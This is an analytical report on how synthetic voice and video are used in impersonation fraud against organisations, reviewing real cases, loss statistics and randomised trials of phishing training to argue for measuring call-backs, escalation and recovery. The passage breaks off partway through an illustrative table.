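# Measuring whether organisations can resist fraud that uses synthetic voice and video

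## How fraud with synthetic voice and video works, and what resisting it means

In impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. Criminals who target an organisation usually pose as a chief executive, lawyer, supplier or colleague to obtain a payment or access to a computer system. The method is old and often requires only email. Criminals now also use synthetic media (deepfakes), which are audio, images or video generated by machine learning to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Criminals use voice clones on the phone and fake faces on video calls to support a story that began in an email.

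It is hard to say how often they do so. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies victims' reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 135 complaints that involved both AI and "business email compromise", meaning fraud that imitates or hijacks business correspondence to get money. Those victims lost $30.3 million. The FBI received 24,768 business email compromise complaints that year, with losses of $3.05 billion, so about one complaint in 180, and 1% of the losses, involved AI. The true share is probably higher, because victims who never noticed that a voice was synthetic have no reason to mention it, but the complaints don't show how much higher. Organisations therefore need defences that work whether or not the voice on the phone is real.

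### One fraud, from first message to lost money

The case that follows is invented. A company with 600 employees makes industrial pumps, and Joan runs its accounts payable desk.

On a Tuesday morning Joan gets an email in the chief executive's name. It says that the company is about to buy a competitor, under the project name Heron, and that an outside lawyer will ring her before lunch. There is a nondisclosure agreement for her to sign. Joan's case is hypothetical, but *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a very similar opening from the indictment in an alleged $129 million fraud. The criminals found the right names with little effort. *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (JPMorganChase, 2026) describes how widely accessible tools can now use public information to tailor a message to a particular person or team in minutes.

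At 11:40 the phone rings and the display shows the law firm's number. This doesn't prove who is calling, because callers can falsify the number. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a cybercrime assessment by the police agency Europol, lists this trick as a major enabler of fraud. The lawyer explains the deal and then brings the chief executive onto the line. Joan has heard him speak at every staff meeting for six years, and she recognises his voice.

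The voice is a clone made from a recorded conference talk. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, note that current systems need only a short reference recording to produce speech that listeners cannot reliably identify as synthetic. As little as ten seconds of audio is enough, according to an assessment by the international police organisation INTERPOL, cited in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. Almost anyone who has spoken in public or recorded a voicemail greeting has supplied that much. Faking a face is not much harder. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study of live face swaps, one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough to put someone else's face into a live video call. Fortune (2025) reported that the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that used to reveal such fakes have largely gone.

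Automation has also made the calls cheap. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that voice phishing (deceptive phone calls meant to obtain money, credentials or access) is unprofitable when a human makes the calls at US wages, but profitable with several of the AI voice models it examined. The scams it studied targeted the general public. Defrauding a company can bring in far more money, so it could always justify paying a human caller. The larger effect of cheap calls is that more small organisations become worth targeting.

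A synthetic voice is only part of what makes the fraud convincing. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) sorts the cues that create false confidence into five groups: voices and faces, signs of institutional authority such as executive titles, contextual detail such as project codenames, the presence of other people on the call, and forged credentials.

The chief executive then tells Joan that the purchase is confidential, that only four people know, and that she must not raise it with anyone until Friday, including the finance director. This instruction is arguably the most damaging part of the fraud, because nearly all of Joan's defences depend on talking to somebody. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) includes a similar scripted call, in which a false chief executive cites a confidential acquisition, asks the employee to bypass the usual approval and deflects a request for verification.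 The paper treats the deflection as a warning sign, since a real chief executive would not ordinarily object to a check through established channels.

The payment instruction is dull by comparison. The lawyer emails account details for a deposit of $480,000, due by three o'clock.

Two controls could still stop the payment. The company's call-back rule requires staff to ring the supposed requester on a number already on file before paying a new account. Joan skips this step because she believes she has just spoken to him, and ringing again seems absurd. Anything above $50,000 also needs approval from a second person who did not take the request. Her colleague in the controller's office opens the request, finds a signed agreement, an invoice and Joan's note that the chief executive confirmed by phone, and approves it. The records show that two people checked the payment, but the colleague relied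 only on Joan's sincere account of the call.

The money leaves at 2:52 and goes to an account that the criminals opened a few weeks earlier. Europol describes how fraudsters get a steady supply of new accounts by exploiting online banks that sign up customers quickly. The money then moves on, perhaps through other banks or into cryptocurrency and across several blockchains. Specialists may handle this stage, since INTERPOL (2026) finds that fraud networks increasingly work with dedicated money laundering groups.

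On Thursday Joan mentions Heron to the real chief executive, who has never heard of it.

Once the money has been sent, recovering it depends mostly on speed. In the United States, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask their bank immediately for a recall and a letter indemnifying the receiving bank, and to file a complaint with full account details. If the case meets the criteria, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. For 2025, the FBI reports 3,574 domestic incidents with $833 million in losses, of which $507 million (61%) was frozen. The rate falls to 58% when international cases are included. Subtracting the domestic figures from the combined totals gives a rate of about 52% for international cases alone.

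Those odds are better than most people would guess, but they apply only to cases in which the FBI team started the process, which presumably leaves out many victims who noticed too late. Frozen money also has yet to be returned to the victim. Joan's company is two days late, and its bank finds that $150,000 is still in the account and the other $330,000 is gone.

### The two usual defences

Organisations mostly prepare people like Joan in two ways, awareness training and simulated phishing. Awareness training is a scheduled security course for all staff, usually held online once a year, with a quiz at the end. In simulated phishing, the organisation sends its own staff harmless deceptive emails and records who clicks. The story in the email, such as a parcel or a changed holiday policy, is called the lure. Many programmes add embedded training, teaching material that appears when an employee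 clicks the link, on the theory that people learn best straight after a mistake.

The drills measure the failure rate, which is the share of people tested who take the unsafe action (in most programmes, a click), and the reporting rate, which is the share who report the message to the organisation. Managers tend to watch the failure rate, although in Joan's case an early report on Tuesday afternoon might have saved most of the money. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails, argues that training should aim to increase reporting as well as reduce clicks, and should teach simple verification habits such as going through a known portal or contact.

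Regulators and insurers have helped to make both defences standard. New York's financial regulator requires the firms it supervises to train staff in cybersecurity, including social engineering, at least once a year, and US health privacy rules require training for the whole workforce. Insurers commonly ask applicants whether they train staff, run simulated phishing and call back before changing payment details. Many frauds begin with a deceived employee, so training looks like the natural remedy, and it costs far less than rebuilding a payment system. It also leaves records that an auditor can check in an afternoon, such as the share of staff who finished the course. It is much harder to check whether an employee would phone to verify a request.

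### What counts as resistance

For whoever owns the money, resistance is the chance that an attempted fraud ends without loss. If the criminal wants access rather than a payment, the loss is the access. Resistance is a property of the whole organisation, including its bank, and is always specific to a type of attempt, because a company that resists clumsy emails may still be deceived by a convincing phone call.

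A fraud must get through several stages to cause a loss, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose criminals try Joan's fraud on 100 similar companies. In 40 of them, the employee prepares the payment. The second approver lets 30 of those payments through, and in 18 of those cases the bank fails to get all the money back. The fraud therefore causes a loss in 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 18% of attempts, so resistance is 82%. If training halved the share of employees who prepare the payment, resistance would rise to 91%. If instead the approvers stopped half of the payments that reached them, rather than a quarter, resistance would rise to 88%, even though employees would be as easy to fool as before.

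Multiplying the probabilities for each stage gives a slightly optimistic result, because the stages are not independent. An attempt that gets past a well-trained employee is likely to be more persuasive than most, so it will tend to persuade the approver too. Improving one stage therefore usually reduces the chance of a successful fraud by less than the multiplication implies.

Four other quantities often stand in for resistance, and each can improve while resistance stays where it was.

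Knowledge of the threat is the easiest thing to measure. Joan took her course in March, scored nine out of ten and could have explained what a deepfake is. But a quiz measures what people can recall when asked, and nobody prompted her that Tuesday. Surveys of intention have a similar limit. Heiding and colleagues gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls and asked how they would probably respond. The answers are informative about persuasion, but they still record what people say they would do.

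Recognition is the ability to tell that a voice or face is fake. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) concludes that unaided listening is not sufficient for reliable detection under realistic conditions. Even if people were better at recognition, it would be the wrong target. An employee can believe the clone completely and still lose nothing because she always calls back. Someone who thinks the voice sounds odd may pay anyway, because insulting the real chief executive feels like a more immediate risk than fraud. Recognition also doesn't help against a human impostor with a good story.

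Rule-following means carrying out the check whatever one believes about the caller. JPMorganChase, for example, advises confirming unusual requests through a separate trusted channel, keeping to established approval procedures and reporting promptly. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds that resilience in corporate settings comes mainly from combining procedures with technical measures, not from any single detection tool. A call-back works equally well however good the clone is, so it should hold up better than recognition as cloning improves. It can still fail if the employee rings the number in the email, believing that she has complied, or if the criminals have already changed the number on file.

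The last of the four is loss, which depends on whether somebody stopped the payment or got the money back. This comes closest to resistance, and the board will ask about it, but a single outcome is little evidence of how the people involved performed. Joan's company would have lost nothing if a clerk at the receiving bank had found the new account suspicious, even though all the company's own controls failed. A year without losses can mean that controls are strong or that no competent criminal tried.

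### Why a fair test needs a control group

Suppose the pump company now trains all 600 employees. Its failure rate in simulated phishing tests falls from 12% in May, before the course, to 8% in September. The training supplier wants credit for this drop of four percentage points (the difference between the two percentages).

Many other things could have caused the change. The September lure may have been less tempting than the one in May. Everyone has heard about Joan. A few habitual clickers may have left the company, and the IT department may have added a warning banner to outside emails. A before-and-after comparison combines the effects of all these things with the effect of the training, and more careful arithmetic can't separate them.

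A control group separates them. The company trains 300 people in June, leaves the other 300 untrained for the time being, and in September sends both groups the same email on the same morning. The banner, the gossip and the easier lure affect both groups alike. If 8% of the trained employees click and 9% of the untrained ones do, then three of the four points would have come without any course, and the training accounts for about one. (Even that is shaky. One point in a group of 300 is three people, which could easily be luck.)

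How people are assigned to the two groups matters a great deal. If the company trains volunteers, it trains people who already care about security and would have clicked less anyway. If it trains the finance department and compares it with the warehouse, the result reflects differences between the two departments' staff. Random assignment, which is like drawing names from a hat, avoids these problems because who gets trained doesn't depend on how careful, busy or suspicious anyone is. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in all such respects, including ones nobody thought to measure, so a difference too large to put down to luck can reasonably be credited to the training. A test with a comparison group and random assignment is called a randomised controlled trial, and medicine uses the same design to test new drugs.

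Such a trial shows the effect only on the outcome it measures. If the company counts clicks, it learns how training affects clicks, but it would need a different test that includes a phone call to learn whether people call back. Calls also make it harder to keep the groups separate, because trained employees talk to their colleagues and one payments team cannot sensibly work under two approval rules at once. In those cases the company should randomly assign whole teams or offices instead of individuals, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves far fewer units to compare.

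## Choosing what to measure from recorded frauds

A company running a trial learns only about the outcome it counts, so someone has to choose that outcome before the trial starts. Real frauds are a good guide because a detailed account usually includes a point when the payment could have been stopped, and a person or rule that did or didn't stop it. The accounts vary a lot in reliability, though. Some are allegations that prosecutors still have to prove, some come from police or the companies themselves, and some come from anonymous newspaper sources.

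### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. The prosecutors allege that the men and their associates took more than $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere, but no court has yet tested the charges. According to the US Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested the men in Spain and the UK between June and September, and extradition requests are pending.

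The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). It reached thousands of companies, according to *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Accounts differ slightly on whom the group approached. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes of lower-level employees, while Brinsa, who quotes the indictment at some length, describes accounting staff with enough authority to approve a large wire transfer. A payments clerk with a high approval limit would fit both descriptions.

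The routine resembled the one that deceived Joan, with an email in the chief executive's name, a call, and a fake lawyer who supplied the account details. According to Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026), the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature platforms such as DocuSign, which staff associate with legitimate paperwork. On the calls, the group allegedly used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes his face. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), which summarises the prosecutors' release, reports that the money went to accounts in nine countries and then into cryptocurrency.

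The lawyer probably mattered more than the technology. To the employee, he was a second source, a stranger from a reputable firm who already knew about the deal. Brinsa reports that the group generally borrowed the names of actual lawyers, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked the lawyer up online would have found a real person with the right job and might reasonably have counted that as a check. Calling the firm's switchboard and asking for him would very likely have exposed the fraud. A survey question about whether staff "verified the caller" would not distinguish between these two actions.

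One defendant, who allegedly played most of the British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". In the part that Brinsa quotes, the lawyer says that the company being acquired is publicly listed, so the law requires particular confidentiality. If an employee asks whether anyone else has signed a nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer is to reply that the chief executive expected this question and that the answer is "not yet".

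If the script is genuine, it is unusually good evidence of what the criminals worried about, because people don't usually write out answers to questions they don't expect. The group seems to have thought that the main threat to the fraud was an employee talking to a colleague, and it prepared for that more carefully than for doubts about the voice.

The fraud failed at one target, a New York investment bank. On 8 October 2024, an employee there received an email in the chief executive's name, with a nondisclosure agreement attached and a lawyer to call about a compliance conversation later that day. The employee authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. According to Brinsa, the indictment covers the back office's action in half a sentence and gives no reason for it.

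It matters why the bank stopped the payment. The back office may have had a rule to hold any first payment to a new account if it exceeded a certain amount, in which case the bank would probably stop the next attempt too. Or a clerk may have known the chief executive's travel plans and thought the request odd, which would be good luck that the bank could not count on again. Both explanations fit the public account equally well.

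About a month later, prosecutors say, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same routine. The sums in the two cases are nearly equal, both victims are banks, and the deception worked on the targeted employee both times. A drill that counted only employees who complied would give both banks the same bad mark, although the first bank lost nothing. Two cases can't show how often a back office catches such payments, but they show that a score based on the first employee alone can miss the back-office check that determines whether the bank loses money.

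The contribution of synthetic media is much less clear. Prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence" in their release but name no tools, and Bot Mutiny points out that they don't explain how the imitation worked in practice. The allegation about cloned voices and faces covers the scheme as a whole. For the October 2024 attempt, Brinsa and Edelson describe a written message and a lawyer to contact, and neither mentions a cloned voice. Some of the $129 million may have been sent because of an email and a convincing human impersonator, without synthetic media.

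### Fideuram

In February 2026 the president of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the large Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), the message asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a foreign deal that interested the parent company. *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (Avico, 2026) reports that the supposed chief executive explained why Intesa, which is far bigger, needed help with its own deal, citing practical reasons why it could not make the transfers alone.

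The criminals then used an AI recreation of a well-known business lawyer's voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). This resembles the alleged New York routine, in which the boss makes the request and a lawyer backs it up.

Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that about €95 million went abroad in a series of transfers, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Banks in several countries worked together to recover roughly €53 million, or 56%. According to Sky TG24, at least €36 million is still missing, which the criminals converted into cryptocurrency. These figures total €89 million, leaving about €6 million unaccounted for. That money may be frozen and not yet returned, or the figures may come from different dates.

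Headlines from Forbes Italia and Avico put the same fraud at €95 million and €36 million respectively. The larger figure is the money sent, and the smaller is the money still missing. An organisation that records its own incidents needs to keep both figures, because the amount sent depends on its payment controls, while the amount still missing depends mostly on how fast it and the banks reacted.

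Fideuram differs from the New York cases in the rank of the person deceived. Most payment controls are designed to catch a mistaken or dishonest employee, and they rely on someone more senior to do so. If the president gives the order, the people who could question it work for him and may treat his instruction as sufficient confirmation. A call from Fideuram to the Intesa chief executive's known number would have shown whether the request was genuine. A test that sends fake requests only to accounts staff would miss this weakness.

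The four Italian accounts of the cloned voice should probably count as one source. They all appeared on 25 September 2026, and Avico credits the story to the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The report may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a court document or a police statement would be.

### Shorter cases

The earliest widely reported case dates from 2019. The head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The caller rang back to say that the parent had reimbursed the money, and later called again to ask for a second payment. By then no reimbursement had arrived and the call was coming from an Austrian number, so the victim refused. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, described the fraud to the Wall Street Journal without naming the company. The insurer believed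 that software had produced the voice, but the main evidence was the victim's memory of a familiar accent and intonation, which a good mimic could also have produced.

Arup, the British engineering firm, lost far more. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London, about a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, but then joined a video call where he saw and heard fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. Afterwards he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Hong Kong police described the method, and Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

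This is the most instructive of the short cases because the employee was rightly suspicious and acted on his suspicion, but settled his doubt on a call that the criminals had arranged. A quiz on warning signs would not have revealed this weakness, because he could already recognise the signs.

Two failed attempts became public in the same year. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages and then a call from a voice that resembled that of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. At WPP, the advertising group, criminals opened a WhatsApp account with a photo of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to set up a Microsoft Teams meeting. In the meeting, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage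 to try to get money and personal details from the head of one of WPP's agencies. WPP confirmed the attempt and credited the vigilance of its staff, which doesn't show what anyone did to stop it.

In Singapore in March 2025, a finance director at a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, then joined a video call with fake executives. The director sent about $499,000. When the criminals asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and raised the alarm, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong secured the full $499,000. As in the 2019 case, a request for more money ended the fraud. Criminals who stop after one payment give the victim fewer reasons to become suspicious, so they probably go unnoticed for longer.

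Another case involved no urgent payment. The US Department of Justice has charged senior staff of a telecommunications company with a multimillion-dollar fraud that included concealing an employee's departure. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the defendants allegedly found someone to pose as the departed employee. Human resources then requested a video call, and the defendants allegedly used an AI program to give the impostor the employee's face. If the allegation is true, synthetic media defeated an extra check that the company ran. The New York accounts contain no evidence of this as direct.

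| Case | Channel | Person deceived | Check | Loss | Recovery | Evidence for synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York investment bank, 2024 | Email, then a false lawyer | Employee who could authorise wires | Effective: back office stopped the wire | None; about $2.85m attempted | Not needed | Court document, for the scheme as a whole; allegation |
| Rhode Island bank, 2024 | Same alleged routine | Employee | No effective check | $2.68m | Not public | Court document, for the scheme as a whole; allegation |
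| Fideuram, 2026 | WhatsApp, then a false lawyer's voice | President | Absent: no successful call-back to the parent company | About €95m sent | About €53m | Press reports, probably from one newspaper |
| UK energy firm, 2019 | Phone | Head of the company | Absent for the first payment; victim refused the next | €220,000 | None known from the criminals | Insurer's statement; company unnamed |
| Arup, 2024 | Message, then video call | Finance employee | Bypassed: employee resolved his doubt on the criminals' own call | HK$200m | None announced | Police and company statements |
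| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp, then phone | Nobody | Effective: a personal question | None | Not needed | Unnamed sources |
| WPP, 2024 | WhatsApp, then Teams meeting | Nobody | Effective, but details not public | None | Not needed | Company statement |
| Singapore company, 2025 | WhatsApp, then video call | Finance director | Absent for the first payment; victim doubted the next | About $499,000 sent | All of it | Police statement |
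| Telecommunications company, 2025 | Video call | Human resources staff | Bypassed: fake face on the call | Multimillion, whole scheme | Not public | US charges; allegation |

Every fraud in the table except the 2019 case and the telecommunications case began with a written message, and four of those messages came by WhatsApp. A company's email filters and simulated phishing programme usually don't cover employees' WhatsApp accounts, so neither would have registered those four approaches.

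"Absent" means only that no account describes an independent check that could have stopped the payment. Fideuram, for example, surely had payment rules, and a fuller account might show that staff followed them exactly.

### What the official totals count

National statistics cover far more incidents than the press does, but contain little detail about how any of them happened. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, publishes totals twice a year. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the headline figures from UK Finance's November report. Payment fraud cost £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier. Authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal persuades the customer to send the money, accounted for £316 million of that, up 22%. This category includes every case in this section's table except the telecommunications one.

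UK Finance put losses from chief-executive fraud in the same half-year at £3.3 million, about 1% of authorised push payment losses. This covers cases in which customers told a member bank that they had paid a criminal posing as the chief executive or another senior person in their own organisation. UK Finance records payments to false suppliers in a different category. The £3.3 million figure doesn't separate frauds that used a cloned voice from those that used only email.

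British businesses seem to lose several times as much to invoice and mandate scams as to criminals posing as chief executives, even allowing for the different periods the figures cover. In these scams the criminal diverts a genuine payment, often by claiming that a supplier has changed its bank details. *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026) reports UK Finance's total of £41.3 million for such scams in 2025, of which £28 million came from business and other non-personal accounts. A company that tests only for a fake call from the boss would be leaving out the larger source of losses.

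One large fraud could also triple the £3.3 million national total for the half-year, so a rise or fall from one report to the next is weak evidence of whether companies are getting better at resisting. A British financial technology company allegedly lost $11,578,474, the largest itemised loss in the New York indictment. That is between £8 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of the period, more than twice the half-year total. Both figures can be correct, because the loss may fall in another period, the company may have paid from a foreign account, or its bank may have put the case in another category.

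The FBI's report on 2025 records the complaints that victims chose to file and the losses they stated. The few complaints that involved both AI and business email compromise averaged about $224,000 each, against $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole. This difference could arise even if AI does not make fraud more lucrative, because victims of large frauds are more likely to investigate and so discover that a voice was synthetic. Criminals may also save their more elaborate methods for richer targets.

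The indictment gives a rough idea of how much the FBI's AI figure misses. Prosecutors itemise six victims, whose losses total $31.9 million, slightly more than the $30.3 million in the FBI's entire AI category for 2025. The periods overlap only partly, and the British company had little reason to complain to an American agency. But if the group took its $129 million at an even pace over 20 months, it took about $77 million in 2025, two and a half times the FBI's figure for all such fraud that year. The gap probably reflects some combination of losses outside the United States, American victims who didn't complain, and complaints that didn't mention AI.

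### Why the record gives no success rate

Money left the organisation in five of the eight attempted payment frauds in the table. This 63% is not a reliable estimate of how often such frauds succeed, because the table includes only attempts that somebody had a reason to make public.

Most failed fraud attempts go unrecorded. An employee who finds a call suspicious hangs up and goes back to work, perhaps mentioning it to a colleague. The Ferrari attempt is public because people talked to a reporter. The attempt on the New York investment bank became public only because investigators pursued the group for other frauds, and even then it took two years.

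Victims have reasons to keep quiet too. A bank that admits to sending €95 million to criminals invites awkward questions from its customers, and the Fideuram story came out seven months after the event. The British energy company is still anonymous. In the New York case, prosecutors identify some victims only by industry and location, and the release doesn't give even those details for the companies that account for about $97 million of the alleged total.

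Newspapers then select again, mostly by the size of the loss. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year and 20 succeed, five of them for very large sums. Reporters hear about four of the five large losses, one of the 15 smaller ones and two of the 980 failures. The public record then holds seven cases, five of them successful, so the fraud appears to work 71% of the time when the true rate is 2%.

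The New York indictment does not solve this problem, although the Associated Press account gives both a total loss and a rough number of targets, "thousands of companies". The six itemised victims lost an average of $5.3 million each. If the others lost similar amounts, the group had about 24 victims, and with between 2,000 and 9,000 targets its success rate was between 0.3% and 1.2%. But prosecutors may well have itemised the largest losses. If the remaining victims lost $1 million each, there were about 103 victims, and the rate could be as high as 5%. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 20, and it is also unclear what "targeted" means. It may include both companies that deleted the first email and companies that spent an hour on the phone with the false lawyer, but only the second group can provide evidence about resistance to a live call.

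The same selection distorts the picture of which defences work. People have retold the Ferrari executive's question about the book many times, but they rarely report cases where a clerk rings a supplier on the usual number, learns that its bank details haven't changed and cancels the payment. Routine call-backs have probably stopped far more fraud than clever questions have, but the public record includes too few of these cases to confirm it.

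A single well-documented fraud can still prove that a particular check can fail in a particular way. The Arup case shows that seeing several colleagues on a video call does not establish who they are. If the allegation is right, the New York investment bank case shows that a payment can go through even though the person who authorised it was deceived. Neither case shows how often such things happen, so an organisation has to run its own tests.

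### Outcomes worth counting

The main outcome should be whether the organisation would have sent money or granted access. A test should also record what the first employee did separately from what everyone after them did, because otherwise the two banks in the indictment would look identical. For each payment that someone stops, it should record who stopped it and why, so that the organisation can tell whether a rule worked or someone made a lucky guess.

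For the first employee, the most useful thing to count is call-backs, defined strictly enough to exclude joining a video call at the requester's invitation or looking up the lawyer's name. The Arup employee would have passed under a looser definition.

A test should record separately whether the employee told anyone before paying. The alleged script suggests that the criminals considered this the most likely way to lose the money, and talking to a colleague can prevent the loss even when the employee has forgotten the official procedure. A realistic test therefore needs the false executive to tell the employee to keep quiet, because without that instruction the test will make consultation look easier than it is.

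Results should be broken down by rank. Fideuram's president and the head of the British energy company were the most senior people in their organisations, and a security team may hesitate to test people at that level. It is just as important to test whether treasury staff will hold a payment that a real president has ordered in good faith. The exercise should be designed so that it moves no real money and humiliates no one.

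Whether the employee recognised the fake can be recorded in the notes. Asking afterwards whether they had doubts is useful, because failing to act on doubts points to a different problem from having none.

The last outcome to measure is the time taken to raise the alarm. The Singapore company paid, which would count as a failure in most drills, but it recovered all the money because the finance director acted within days. Recording only whether an employee reported the incident would hide the difference between a report made after ten minutes and one made after two days. Measurement should start when the payment leaves and stop when somebody reaches the bank's fraud desk, because a report left in a security mailbox over the weekend doesn't freeze an account.

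## Judging whether phishing training changes behaviour

Few organisations have run controlled experiments using fake calls from their chief executive. Many send staff simulated phishing emails, though, and a handful have randomly assigned which employees also receive training, which allows a fair comparison. These trials mostly count clicks, not whether staff stop a fraudulent payment. But clicks at work are real behaviour, unlike quiz answers, and the training deals directly with suspicious emails, so if training changes behaviour anywhere, it should do so in these trials.

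### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health. The data cover 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and finance staff.

The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people and sent everyone one email a month. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an error page, as if the link were broken. In the other groups, a click led to embedded training. One group got a static page of general tips, and another got an interactive exercise with questions about a sample email. The last two groups got the same two formats, one each, but based on the email that had just fooled them.

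Different sets of employees received the ten lures in different orders. Each set included people from all five groups, so the more tempting emails went to trained and untrained people alike.

Averaged over the ten lures, just under 14% of the control group clicked, against about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The averages for the four kinds of training were within 0.3 points of each other. Results for individual lures varied more. For an email about a problem with a login account, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1% of the trained employees. For one about vacation policy, 31% of the control group clicked, as did between 30% and 32% of each trained group.

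Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. It gives an odds ratio of 0.905, which means that the odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were about a tenth lower in the trained groups than in the controls. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.863 to 0.950. This excludes 1, the value for no effect, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

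Applying the odds ratio of 0.905 to the control group's 13.8% failure rate gives 12.6%, a reduction of a little over one percentage point. This is smaller than the raw difference, perhaps because the model adjusts for earlier failures, some of which the training may have prevented. By either measure, the training helped slightly.

In the invented example of 100 frauds against companies like Joan's, 40 employees prepared the payment. If training reduced that number in the same proportion as it reduced clicks, 35 would still prepare it, and resistance would rise only slightly, from 82% to 84%. Even that rise assumes that lessons about email carry over fully to a live call.

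The 1.7-point difference is an average across all staff, including people who never saw a training page. Only employees who click see embedded training, and fewer than one in ten clicked in the first month. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. If that share grew evenly, an average of about 30% of staff had already clicked when each email arrived from the second month on. If the whole benefit fell on those people, it made them perhaps four to six points less likely to click, but the employer's overall click rate still fell by only 1.7 points.

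The control group also got a dead link after an odd email, which may have made some people more suspicious. That would make the training look slightly less effective than it is.

### Few people read the training page

The training could hardly have helped most of the people who saw it, because they left almost at once. Ho and colleagues recorded how long each page stayed open, and at least half of the sessions in every format ended within about ten seconds. Between 37% and 51% of sessions, depending on the format, lasted zero seconds, although browsers that block the timing script may account for some of these. Employees completed 24% of sessions by pressing a button at the end.

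Boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to be the reason. Employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

Laboratory studies have reported much better results for this kind of training, probably in large part because participants pay more attention to it. In one study that Ho and colleagues mention, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. People who volunteer for a phishing study will read a page about phishing, whereas a nurse between patients has other work to do.

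In an earlier trial, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, found that some employees feared the training page was part of the attack. One closed the browser with Windows Task Manager and asked the help desk what to do. Closing the page is sensible after clicking a bad link, but it means the employee doesn't read the lesson.

Interviews at a large Swiss company suggest that reading the page might not have helped much. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of three tests. Most had not gone through the material, often for lack of time, and those who had read it felt they already knew what it said. They could list the usual warning signs but had not been thinking about them while working through a full inbox. If inattention is the main problem, a page of facts seems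 poorly suited to fixing it. However, the interviewees were volunteers from about 200 people invited, so they may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

### Does finishing the training help?

The most hopeful result in the San Diego trial comes from the interactive groups, where Ho and colleagues compared the minority of employees who had completed at least one exercise with those who had completed none. The completers had lower odds of failing later tests (odds ratio 0.809, confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). If the exercise caused this difference, an employer might do well to make everyone finish it.

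Employees were offered the exercise at random, but they chose whether to finish it. Someone who patiently answers every question on a training page may also read emails patiently. The same self-selection problem arises when only volunteers are trained.

Ho and colleagues use the static pages to argue against the possibility that employees who finished the interactive exercise were simply more careful people. Employees also chose whether to finish the static pages, but those who did fared no better afterwards than those who didn't (odds ratio 1.059, confidence interval 0.978 to 1.146). If finishers were simply more careful, they should have done better in both formats. Ho and colleagues take the difference between the formats as some evidence that the interactive exercise teaches something, though they don't rule out a selection effect.

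The argument works only if the same sort of people finish each format, and that probably isn't the case. An employee can finish a static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, but has to answer all the questions to finish the exercise. Employees completed 33% of sessions with the general static page and 16% with the general exercise. Those who finish a static page may therefore include people who just want to clear the screen and would have abandoned the exercise.

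A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Take 1,000 employees and suppose that neither format teaches them anything.

| Type of employee | Number | Fail the next test | Finish a static page | Finish an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers | 200 | 30 (15%) | Yes | Yes |
| Button-pressers | 100 | 24 (24%) | Yes | No |
| Page-closers | 700 | 119 (17%) | No | No |

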